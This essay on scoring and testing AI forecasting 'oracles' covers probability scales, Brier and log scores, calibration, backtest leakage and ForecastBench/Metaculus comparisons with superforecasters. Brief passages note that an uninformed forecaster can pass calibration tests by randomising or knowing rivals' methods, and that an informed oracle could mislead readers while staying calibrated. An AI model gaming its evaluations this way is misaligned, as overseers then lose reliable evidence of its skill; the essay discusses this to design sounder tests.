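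| Team's threshold | Estimates that lead to the wrong action, 11-step scale | Largest extra loss | Estimates that lead to the wrong action, ratio scale | Largest extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1–5% | 80 | 0.65–1% | 7 |
| 20% | 15–20% | 5 | None | 0 |
| 40% | 35–40% | 5 | 40–50% | 10 |

The reward should suit the scale. Under the Brier score, an oracle that estimates 2% does equally well by answering 1% or 3%, and loses only 0.0003 more by answering 0.1%. Under the logarithmic score, 3% does better than 1%, and the penalty for 0.1% is much heavier. But that penalty is infinite if an event happens after a forecast of 0%, so the logarithmic score works only on scales that, like this one, omit 0% and 100%.

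The two scores also represent readers with different thresholds. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic score, as Flores and colleagues explain, spreads the weight evenly in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts about as much as the range from 1% to 10%. A probability scale with equal steps therefore suits the Brier score's readers, while steps of equal ratio are closer to what the logarithmic score's readers need. The choice of score can also affect which method for combining several forecasts looks best, as *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) points out.

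Some risks are far below 0.1%. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) concerns harmful outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which become nearly certain to occur when enough people use a model. It proposes a score that penalises errors of the same ratio roughly equally and stays finite when the estimate is zero. Designers can also make the score penalise underestimates more than overestimates. Extending the ratio scale down to one in a billion would take twelve more answers, or one more bit. A scale of equal steps would need a billion steps, or about 30 bits, to reach that low.

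### A scale made of words

Intelligence agencies have long used short scales, usually in words. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence also known as ICD 203, requires US analysts to express likelihood in one of two sets of seven terms:

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
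| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

This scale carries at most 2.81 bits, but it is more useful to the release team than the 11-step scale because one of its boundaries falls at 20%. The team can release after "very unlikely" and delay after "unlikely", although a reader without the table might well find "unlikely" reassuring. The scale doesn't help the team with a 1% threshold, because even "almost no chance" starts at 1%.

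An oracle gains nothing by using words, since a scale of seven words carries as many bits as a scale of seven numbers and is easier to misread. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the plan about a 30% chance of success but told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". Kennedy took this to mean that the odds were favourable. A survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers, published by the CIA, found fair agreement about the meaning of "likely" and "probable" but none about "possible" or "we believe". The policy officers consistently attached lower probabilities to the expressions than the analysts did. Agencies have also experimented with numbers. According to a history from the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency put percentages into two of its main report series in 1976.

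### What rounding cost real forecasters

The story of the Bay of Pigs comes from *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018), which measures how much accuracy such scales lose. It uses 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a given date. The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015.

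Friedman and colleagues rounded each forecast to the middle of its step and compared the Brier scores before and after. They tried the seven unequal steps of ICD 203, seven equal steps, three steps (like "low", "moderate" and "high confidence") and two steps (like "we judge", which only implies that something is more likely than not). They calculated the percentage change in score for each question, then took the mean and median across all questions.

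| Increase in Brier score, mean (median) | ICD 203 | Seven equal steps | Three steps | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 0.7% (0.9%) | 1.9% (1.2%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 31.4% (22.1%) |
| Untrained individuals | 0.5% (0.6%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 15.0% (9.9%) |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% (1.7%) | 40.4% (10.2%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

The formula for evenly spread forecasts gives an increase of only 12.5% in the Brier score with two steps. These forecasts were far from evenly spread, and 19% of them were exactly 0% or 100%. Rounding a correct 0% to 25% adds 0.0625 to its Brier score, three times the average increase under the formula.

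The percentage increases for superforecasters are so large partly because their original Brier scores were so low. If a superforecaster gives 2% to something that does not happen, the score is 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 25% raises the score to 0.0625, an increase of more than 15,000%, though the absolute increase is only about 0.06. The medians are less sensitive to such cases and still show that coarse scales hurt the best forecasters most.

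The results also favour unequal steps. ICD 203 and the equal scale both have seven answers, but superforecasters lost much less with ICD 203, whose outermost steps are much narrower. On the equal scale, Friedman and colleagues found that superforecasters' median loss was 32% for forecasts below 14% and only 1% for those near 50%. For forecasters as a whole, rounding the most extreme forecasts slightly improved the median Brier score, probably because it corrected some overconfidence. So fine steps near 0% help only if the forecaster can tell small risks apart.

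Friedman and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of equal steps at which they could no longer detect a loss. For superforecasters this number averaged 11.3, close to the 11-step scale. A finer scale could still be useful, because a small loss is easier to detect in a longer record and an oracle could be more accurate than a superforecaster.

The study has other limits. Nobody randomly assigned forecasters to different scales, so it shows the effect of rounding forecasts afterwards, not how people would forecast if they had only seven words to choose from. The forecasters were volunteers, and they made their forecasts an average of 76 days before a question closed. Every question was about a future event, but intelligence analysts must also judge present facts, such as whether a country is building a weapon.

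The rounding schemes did not include ratio steps either. *Precision of Sets of Forecasts* tested steps in odds and log-odds on forecasts from the website Metaculus. The site's own prediction seemed to support finer steps than its community's prediction did, though the difference was hard to read from the graphs.

Friedman and colleagues accept that a few percentage points often make no difference to a decision, but they argue for precision because analysts cannot always know in advance where those points will matter most. Extra precision carries a risk if designers distrust an oracle, so they have reason to work out its readers' likely thresholds before adding steps to its scale.

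## How a record of forecasts is scored

Well-placed steps help only if the oracle's numbers are accurate, and a team can learn almost nothing about that from one answer. A single outcome can refute only an answer of 0% or 100%. Suppose the oracle gives a 10% chance that a release will go badly, the team releases its model, and the release goes badly. The oracle may have misjudged the risk, or 10% may have been correct, since one in ten such releases would then be expected to go badly. Foster and Vohra (2011) raise the same doubt in their survey *Calibration* about a forecast of a 25% chance of rain on a day when it rains.

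A single outcome can still favour one forecaster over another. If the oracle put the risk of a bad release at 10% and a rival put it at 42%, a bad release would be 4.2 times as likely under the rival's forecast, and a good release would be about 1.6 times as likely under the oracle's. These ratios multiply over many independent questions, so a difference in skill eventually becomes clear.

A long record can also show that a forecaster is poorly calibrated when there is no other forecaster to compare with. Foster and Vohra quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock on ten-year forecasts that pundits made between 1985 and 2005. No single outcome could have refuted any of these forecasts, but the record as a whole showed large errors. Optimists gave 65% to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time, and pessimists gave 70% to bleak ones that came true 12% of the time.

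### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score of a record into three parts. Suppose an oracle has made N forecasts using K different answers. It gave the answer Pₖ on nₖ occasions, and the event followed with frequency fₖ. If b is the base rate, the frequency of the event over the whole record, then

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty, where

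reliability = Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − Pₖ)²,

resolution = Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − b)²,

uncertainty = b(1 − b).

Reliability measures the gap between the oracle's probabilities and how often the predicted events happened. Despite the name, lower is better, and a perfectly calibrated oracle has a reliability of 0. Resolution measures how well the answers separate risky cases from safe ones, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the questions.

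In *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, Siegert derives the formula by comparing the scores of three sets of forecasts for the same events: the original answers, the answers adjusted so that each probability matches how often events given that probability happened, and the base rate for every event. Reliability is how much the adjustment improves the score. Resolution is how much better the adjusted answers score than the base rate, and uncertainty is the base rate's own score.

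For the oracle that answers 2% four times in five and 42% otherwise, resolution is

0.8 × (0.02 − 0.10)² + 0.2 × (0.42 − 0.10)² = 0.0256.

| Oracle's answers | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 2% or 42% | 0 | 0.0256 | 0.09 | 0.0644 |
| The same, rounded to 0% or 40% | 0.0004 | 0.0256 | 0.09 | 0.0648 |
| 5% or 25%, but harm follows the second only 15% of the time | 0.005 | 0.0025 | 0.09 | 0.0925 |

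The oracle that always outputs 10% is as well calibrated as the 2%/42% oracle, but it is useless to the release team, which would release every time anyway. The forecasts in the last row carry some information but are so exaggerated that they score worse than a constant 10%.

Its users could correct the exaggeration. Zhu and Ebert note that statistical adjustment can always repair reliability but cannot improve resolution. If an oracle gives the same answer before safe and dangerous releases, relabelling that answer won't separate them. Foster and Hart (2023) show in *Calibeating* that users can make the repair without hindsight. Each time the oracle gives an answer, they replace it with how often the event has followed that answer so far. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by at least the reliability term, whatever the outcomes. A team could keep a table of these frequencies outside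 the machine.

If an oracle is calibrated, readers who take its numbers at face value and always choose the best action for the number they hear have no regret, meaning that no other fixed response to each answer would have served them better. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) shows that this holds for any bounded losses. The team that hears 10% every time and always releases has no regret, but it has gained nothing from the oracle.

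Scoring forecasters on calibration alone can favour the worse one. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a conclave of 100 cardinals in which forecasters give each cardinal a probability of becoming pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to the rest. The second forecaster is less well calibrated, since 20% of the front-runners won, but is more useful. The Brier score ranks them correctly, at 0.0085 for the second and 0.0099 for the first.

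Brier scores from different sets of questions are not comparable, because the uncertainty term differs. Within a mixed set, questions with an even chance affect the score most. In another example from Paleka and colleagues, half the questions have a base rate of 50% and half have a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows only the base rate of the others scores about 0.125. A forecaster who knows only the base rate of the rare events but lowers the score on the even questions from 0.25 to 0.15 gets a better overall score, about 0.10. A team with a 1% threshold needs the first forecaster, so it should score rare risks separately.

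The base rate may also be too easy to beat. Siegert analysed 27 years of forecasts of European summer temperatures, using a similar score measured in degrees. The forecasts had a resolution of 0.079 compared with the long-run average, but only 0.043 compared with a simple forecast based on the previous summer. Temperatures were rising, and the previous summer's figure already reflected much of that trend. Similarly, if large AI models cause most of the harm, an oracle that bases its forecasts only on model size will look skilful compared with a constant forecast of 10%.

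Resolution tends to look too high in a short record. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that the standard calculation overstates what recalibration could achieve. Suppose an oracle picks one of eleven answers at random for each of 100 questions with a 10% base rate. By chance, harm will follow some answers more often than others, so the calculation will give an average resolution of about 0.009. That is a third of the 2%/42% oracle's resolution, even though the random oracle has no information.

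### A calibrated forecaster who knows nothing

A forecaster that always repeats the base rate stays calibrated only while the base rate stays the same. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster that knows nothing about the subject can become calibrated whatever happens, if it sees past outcomes and can randomise its answers. Hart (2022) reports in *Calibrated Forecasts* that many journals immediately rejected the paper because the result "cannot be true", and that the paper took seven years to be published.

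Hart's proof uses a game between a forecaster and a rainmaker, who chooses each day's weather to make the forecaster look badly calibrated. Both remember all past weather and forecasts. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, the rainmaker can work out the next forecast, then make it rain if that forecast is below 50% and keep the day dry otherwise. Each forecast then differs by at least 50 percentage points from the frequency of rain on the days it was given. If the forecaster randomises, the rainmaker has to choose the weather without knowing what the forecast will be.

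To see why randomising is enough, suppose the rainmaker had to reveal its strategy first, including any randomisation. The forecaster could then calculate the chance of rain each day and announce it, rounded to the nearest step. Over a long period, the frequency of rain would match the announced chances, apart from rounding and luck. So the forecaster has a good reply to every strategy the rainmaker might reveal.

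John von Neumann's minimax theorem states that in a finite game between two opponents who may randomise, it makes no difference which of them reveals a strategy first. There must therefore be a single randomised forecasting rule that does well against every strategy for choosing the weather, and so against every possible sequence of weather, without using any meteorology. The proof shows only that such a rule exists, but others have since constructed simple ones.

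Hart also calculates how many forecasts are needed for calibration. On the 11-step scale, 1,100 forecasts are enough to guarantee an expected calibration error (the average distance between answers and frequencies) of at most 10 percentage points. For steps of one point and an error of one point, the same formula requires 1,010,000 forecasts. The first guarantee is weak for rare harms, since an oracle that always outputs 0% has an error of only 10 points if the base rate is 10%. But it holds even against an opponent who is trying to defeat the forecaster. Forecasters of real events seldom face such an opponent, and a forecaster who just repeats a stable base rate will look calibrated much sooner.

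Making the test stricter, for example by checking calibration separately on days that follow rain, does not solve the problem, according to Foster and Vohra's survey. Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that if a test ends after a finite number of forecasts, and someone who knows the true probabilities would almost always pass it, then an ignorant forecaster can pass it too. Keeping the test secret doesn't help, because the forecaster can prepare for a random mixture of all the tests it might face.

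Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed catching ignorant forecasters by comparing them with rivals, checking each forecaster's calibration separately for each probability its rivals give. If one forecaster says 10% whenever a better-informed rival says 42%, examiners can tell from the outcomes on those occasions which of them is right. The ignorant forecaster can still pass if it knows both the rival's method and how the examiners will compare the two, so the examiners should keep the rival's method from the oracle.

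Whether an ignorant forecaster can pass a test also depends on its computing power. Lance Fortnow and Vohra designed a quick test that such a forecaster can pass only if it can factor large numbers efficiently, which most computer scientists consider unlikely to be possible. The survey concludes that people should be sceptical when a vastly more complicated forecaster passes a simple test. This would apply to an advanced oracle tested by humans.

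A certificate of calibration therefore shows that an oracle's probabilities have matched past frequencies, but not that the oracle has any information about the next case. An informed oracle can also mislead its readers while staying calibrated. The certificate should at least give the oracle's resolution, and its Brier score beside that of a simple reference forecast on the same questions. Rewarding the oracle for its Brier score on each question also helps, because the oracle then gains nothing by choosing an answer to offset past errors.

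### How many questions a test needs

To compare two forecasters, a team should ask both the same questions and take the difference between their Brier scores on each one. If d is the average difference the team wants to detect and s is the standard deviation of the differences, the number of independent questions it needs is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s/d)².

The figure 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference where none exists to 5%, and 0.84 gives the test 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If s is 0.1, which is an assumption, detecting a difference of 0.01 takes about 785 questions. Detecting half that difference takes four times as many. For the simple oracles, s follows from their answers:

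| Comparison | Average difference | Standard deviation | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two forecasters a little apart | 0.01 | 0.1 (assumed) | 785 |
| 2%/42% oracle and a constant 10% | 0.0256 | 0.148 | 262 |
| 5%/15% oracle and a constant 10% | 0.0025 | 0.030 | 1,100 |

The 2%/42% oracle nearly halves the release team's losses, but showing that it beats a constant forecast still takes 262 questions. If each question runs for 90 days and the oracle must stay unused until that question closes, the test will last 65 years. To shorten the test, designers would have to use questions that close sooner or run many separate copies of the oracle on different questions.

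Checking that an answer of 10% means 10% also takes many forecasts. Even if the oracle is calibrated, 100 such forecasts could easily be followed by anywhere from about 4 to 16 bad outcomes. A finer scale is harder to check because it leaves fewer forecasts for each answer. A thousand forecasts spread evenly over an 11-step scale give about 90 for each answer, but only about ten on a scale of whole percentage points.

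Forecasts of small risks need the longest records to check. If an oracle calls 300 releases nearly safe and none goes badly, the team can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate of harm is below about 1%. If the true rate were 1%, 300 good outcomes in a row would still happen about 5% of the time. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the team would need about 3,000 releases without harm.

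At such low rates, mistakes in recording outcomes affect the measured rate more than the harm itself does. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1–5% when an AI search system determined the outcomes. If examiners record 1% of outcomes wrongly, a true risk of 0.1% will appear as 1.1%. These errors also distort the reward. In a simple model with true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%, Paleka and colleagues show that a forecaster facing the logarithmic score would do better to keep every forecast between about 2% and 98%. An oracle trained on that reward would avoid the smallest answers on a ratio scale even when they were correct.

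All these sample sizes assume independent questions. If ten questions about one AI model all depend on the same security flaw, they provide little more evidence than one question. A common formula divides the number of questions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number in each related group and ρ is the correlation between their score differences. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3, 785 questions count as about 212 independent ones, and the team would need about 2,900 to match 785 independent ones. The conclave is an extreme case, because its 100 questions all depend on a single election.

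Correlation between outcomes can also put a reckless forecaster first. Paleka and colleagues imagine a hidden coin toss that gives every later toss in a series either a two-thirds or a one-third chance of heads. A forecaster who doesn't know the hidden result should say 50% each time and can expect a Brier score of 0.25. One who guesses that the hidden toss favored heads, and so always says 67%, can expect 0.22 if right and 0.33 if wrong. If enough forecasters guess each way, one of them will almost certainly win a long series, although those who guess do worse on average than those who say 50%. An election can similarly affect the outcomes of hundreds of questions about politics and the economy. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods with different starting dates, so that one lucky guess can't decide the result.

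### Live questions and past events

The safest way to test a forecasting system is to ask it about events that have not happened yet, wait for the outcomes and then score its answers. Paleka and colleagues call this the gold standard, but it can take months or years. Most researchers therefore use backtesting, in which they give a system only the information available at some past date and ask about events whose outcomes they already know. Backtesting gives immediate results, but information from after that date can leak into the test in several ways.

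The choice of test questions can reveal their answers. Suppose examiners in 2025 ask a system to forecast, as if it were 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth II will live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the examiners already know the answer, it must be "no", and the system can infer this without forecasting. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a test set that Halawi and colleagues published in 2024 concerned events that had resolved early and needed no forecasting. In another set, at least 10% of the questions were trivial. Examiners can avoid this problem by using only questions for which they could by now have confirmed every possible outcome.

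Questions written from old news reports have a different flaw, because newspapers mostly report what happened. One asked whether somebody would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would have asked that beforehand. Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 language model on such questions and gave it no news to read. It learned to recognise the kind of answer these questions have, and chose the right one from four options up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

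Search engines let in later facts even when examiners restrict the dates. A page dated January 2024 mentioned a Nobel Prize announced that October. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 ranked American politics highly, although the date became famous only in 2021. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes four layers of protection: date filters, an AI system that looks for leaks, date limits on other tools, and blocks on websites that announce outcomes. Paleka and colleagues point out that removing suspicious pages can also inflate a system's score, because the original version of an updated page may have contained misleading news that would have worsened the forecast. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) supports replacing date-filtered search with stored copies of the web from before the event. This suits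 a sealed oracle, since its designers already choose what it reads.

Using stored pages doesn't remove what a system learned in training. Developers publish a cutoff date for each model's knowledge, but they don't guarantee it. Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023. When they told it that the cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of that month's meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. It may have guessed, since in October the press had discussed a possible visit. Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't work either, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because models can't reliably judge when they could have learned a fact.

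Examiners often look for such leaks by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this comparison is uninformative. Four leading models appeared to have leaks even when every question resolved after their cutoffs and they couldn't have memorised the answers. This is because models know more about the period just before their cutoff, so they forecast events close to it better. Measuring a leak requires outside information, such as a comparable model known not to have the leak. Using their own method, Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage at the dates they tested in five models that the usual comparison would have flagged. A good score on past events may therefore reflect real forecasting ability, but the score alone can't establish that.

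Testing only on events after the release date avoids most of the problem with training data, because a model's weights usually don't change after release. But there are few such events to test a new model on, and developers keep moving training cutoffs closer to release dates and replacing models sooner. The questions left for a backtest are therefore mostly short-term, and skill at forecasting next week may be a poor guide to skill over the 90 days that matter to the release team. A backtest can still help a team discard weak oracles with little effort before it starts a live test of the rest.

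## Comparison with superforecasters

Superforecasters set the highest human standard of comparison for a live test. In a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers of the University of Pennsylvania and her colleagues, cited by the Hindustan Times, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. A forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch's AI system produces one in ten minutes for a few dollars. If the release team could lose millions of dollars, both fees are trivial, and the team should choose mainly on accuracy.

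### How ForecastBench works

The best-known comparison is ForecastBench, an ongoing test from the Forecasting Research Institute. Each round has 500 yes-or-no questions about outcomes a week to ten years ahead. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from templates using series such as share prices, interest rates and temperatures. The other half are market questions, which come from the forecasting platforms Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One market question was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

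The human forecasts all date from 2024. According to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025), the institute drew up 200 questions and gave each person 20 at random. It then took the median of the superforecasters' answers to each question. *ForecastBench* (2024) reports the first results, in which the superforecasters beat the best language model (p = 0.01).

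*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public code and data, counts 39 superforecasters, who all forecast on 21 July 2024. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions and 521 dataset questions had resolved. The overall score is the plain average of the market score and the dataset score, so one market question counts about nine times as much as one dataset question.

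AI systems in 2026 answer different questions from those the superforecasters answered. To make the Brier scores comparable, the institute subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the forecaster's score. On the main leaderboard, the difficulty of a market question is the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts are due. Dataset questions have no price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from how well other forecasters did on them.

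Suppose a group of people scores 0.10 on questions with an average difficulty of 0.12, and an AI system scores 0.06 on questions with an average difficulty of 0.05. The AI system has the better raw score, but subtracting the average difficulty gives the people −0.02 and the AI system +0.01, so the people rank higher. The institute tested this method on simulated forecasters whose true skill it knew. The adjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for plain Brier scores.

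Since March 2026 the leaderboard has shown the result as a Brier Index. Epoch AI describes the scale: 100% is perfect, 50% is an uninformed guess and 0% is as wrong as possible. For market questions, the formula is

index = 100 × (1 − √(A + C)),

where A is the adjusted score and C is the average difficulty of all the market questions in the pool. The superforecasters' raw score was 0.0830 on questions with a difficulty of 0.1003, which makes A −0.0173. With C at 0.0769 in August 2026, their index was 75.6.

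In April the index had been 80.3. No superforecaster had changed a forecast in between, but C had risen by more than a third as harder questions entered the pool. Index values from different months are therefore not comparable, even for the same forecaster.

### From a human lead to likely parity

In October 2025 superforecasters still led clearly, with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review from Metaculus, adds that the median member of the public had fallen from second place to 22nd within a year. At the time, the institute projected that models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028, based on a steady improvement of 0.016 a year.

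AI systems caught up with the superforecasters first on dataset questions, in May 2026. An AI system first passed them on market questions on 29 June. On 16 July the institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system came from Cassi AI, and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

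The institute tested the hypothesis that each system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. A value of 0.41 means that, between equally accurate forecasters, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in that direction 41% of the time. Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none, and with 57 resolved market questions for the superforecasters, the test would miss many differences that matter.

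The institute said that the 95% intervals overlapped substantially, and Dominus gives figures for the market questions. In August, Cassi's system had an index of 76.6, one point above the superforecasters. When converted to the same index, the 95% intervals are about 73.3 to 80.9 for Cassi and 72.6 to 79.6 for the superforecasters, so each score lies well inside the other's interval.

News reports sometimes rely on a second, preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions and admits a system after about ten days instead of 50. In March, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on this leaderboard, but three of them had fallen below them by mid-April as more questions resolved. In July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

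### Good Judgment's objections

The sharpest criticism has come from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts to governments and businesses and so has a commercial interest in their staying ahead. It made its case in April in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* and again after the parity announcement in *Not So Fast*. The company objects that the comparison uses human forecasts from July 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. The superforecasters had many questions and little time, worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Developers now know where the dataset questions come from and can train for them, which the superforecasters couldn't do. Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the market prices they are given, which matters most for the comparison with prediction markets.

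The institute had warned of some of these problems in its July post. It said that extrapolating from 2024 grows less reliable with time, that rankings may shift as questions resolve, and that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It promised a new round with superforecasters and new dataset questions for autumn 2026. Good Judgment replied that a new round with the old design would only provide a newer baseline, which would become outdated in the same way.

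The age of the human record probably does not determine the ranking on market questions. Dominus checked whether the superforecasters' questions had been unusually favourable or unfavourable to them. Adjusting for the mix of close and nearly settled questions improves their score by 0.0006, while Cassi's lead is 0.0047. A harder problem is that the adjustment assumes the market was equally accurate in 2024 and 2026. If traders have improved since 2024, recent questions look easier than they are, and the AI systems get too little credit. The error runs the other way if traders have got worse.

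Different working conditions could easily change the ranking. Cassi's lead would disappear if the superforecasters' raw Brier score improved by 6%, from 0.083 to 0.078. Good Judgment cites randomised trials in which teams consistently beat individuals. Its smallest commissions normally use at least 16 superforecasters, who can update their forecasts as news comes in. Good Judgment says ForecastBench averaged about eight per question. If so, each of the 39 participants answered about 40 of the 200 questions, twice the planned number.

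Developers' knowledge of the dataset questions could change the overall ranking, because those questions make up half of the score. That knowledge can't explain the narrow AI lead on market questions. Good Judgment replies that some market questions are effectively dataset questions, and the question about the warmest July supports this.

The company also complains that ForecastBench accepts only yes-or-no questions and doesn't score reasoning, while the company's clients want explanations and whole ranges of outcomes. These limits are not defects in a test of a low-bandwidth oracle, because such an oracle outputs only probabilities.

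### Professionals and bots on the same questions

Metaculus avoids the difficulty adjustment by putting the same questions to people and AI systems at about the same time. When Metaculus (2026) launched its FutureEval benchmark in February, its professional forecasters, whom it calls Pros, were ahead of the AI models, but the company projected that the models would pass them by mid-2027. Like Good Judgment, Metaculus chose its forecasters for their records, but Pros are not necessarily superforecasters in Good Judgment's sense.

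Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* compares ten Pros with AI entrants, called bots, on the same 99 questions, forecast between January and April 2026. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots had the last hour and a half, and neither group could see the other's forecasts. Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their results on separate questions, so that no bot was chosen because of luck on the shared ones. It then compared the bots' combined forecast with the Pros', using the median on yes-or-no questions.

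The head-to-head score for a question is 100 × ln(b/h), where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the human Pros gave to what happened. A score of zero means they were equally accurate. If the bots gave an event 80%, the Pros gave it 85% and it happened, the bots score −6.1.

| Season | Bots' average score against Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
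| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which reports a two-sided p-value of 0.935. The interval in the table is derived from that p-value. In spring, the bots scored −2.51 on the yes-or-no questions alone, meaning they typically gave the actual outcome 2.5% less probability than the Pros did. In the second quarter of 2025, the shortfall was 14%.

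The Pros have led every season, but their last two leads are too small to rule out chance. Metaculus warns against calling the spring result a tie, because 99 questions are too few to establish one. Given how much the scores varied between questions, Metaculus would need about 1,650 questions, or more than 16 seasons at the current rate, to have an 80% chance of confirming a real gap of 1.25 points.

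Good Judgment's complaint about working conditions applies less to these results. The Pros made fresh forecasts, had days to think and could confer, yet their advantage almost disappeared. In July, Good Judgment could still point out that the Pros had won every season "by a large margin", but the two seasons published since do not support that claim. The Pros could confer only in writing, which is less than the structured teamwork that the company recommends, so a good team of superforecasters might do better.

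### What a first place can show

On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, told the Hindustan Times that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

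The result is weaker evidence than a paired comparison, partly because the entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters and most of them answer only some of the questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that only 54 of the 1,130 people in the spring Cup forecast more than three quarters of the questions. The Cup also rewards forecasting early and updating often, because points go to the entrants whose forecasts are closest for longest. A bot can do this on every question with little effort, while a low-bandwidth oracle answers each question only once.

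Rankings also depend on luck, and they don't show how large the gaps are. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reproduces the table for 20 August, when AI systems held first, fourth and fifth place. About two weeks later they held first, second and fifth. Preseen, the company de Neufville works with, came third in the spring and missed the top five in the summer. In August AI systems held five of the top ten places. If all ten contenders had been equally skilled, AI systems would still have taken both first and second place 22% of the time by chance.

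A paired test from the same summer gives a different impression. Wilson ranked Pros and bots individually, and Pros took the first four places and six of the top ten. Luck could have affected that ranking too, but everyone was ranked on the same questions, and the humans were professionals.

In November, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* cited ForecastBench and the Cup to support the claim that AI forecasters "equal or beat top human performance". The evidence supports rough parity on ordinary questions, but not yet superior performance. Questions about what would follow from a particular action, such as the release team's, are a separate matter. Earlier claims of parity, such as one for the AIA Forecaster, mostly rested on backtests, which *AI forecasting in 2026* treats as unreliable because of leaks.

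### A fair test for a restricted oracle

None of these comparisons tested an oracle confined to a short list of answers and a fixed set of documents. Cassi's system searches for current information, breaks questions into smaller ones and combines several models. A sealed oracle may do worse, so the release team would need to test it separately.

The oracle and the superforecasters should answer the same questions, so that no adjustment for difficulty is needed. The questions should resemble the ones the team will later ask, such as whether a newly released model will lead to a serious security breach within 90 days. Everyone should submit a final answer at the same hour, because somebody who answered a week late would know whether a breach had occurred in the first week.

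Equal information is harder to arrange. If the oracle reads only stored documents while people search the web and telephone experts, a human win may reflect better sources rather than better judgement. The team could use two groups of superforecasters. One would see only the oracle's documents, for a fair test of judgement. The other would research freely and work together, as Good Judgment recommends, and its lead over the oracle would show how much accuracy the team gives up by relying on a sealed machine. The oracle and both groups should have the same access to market prices.

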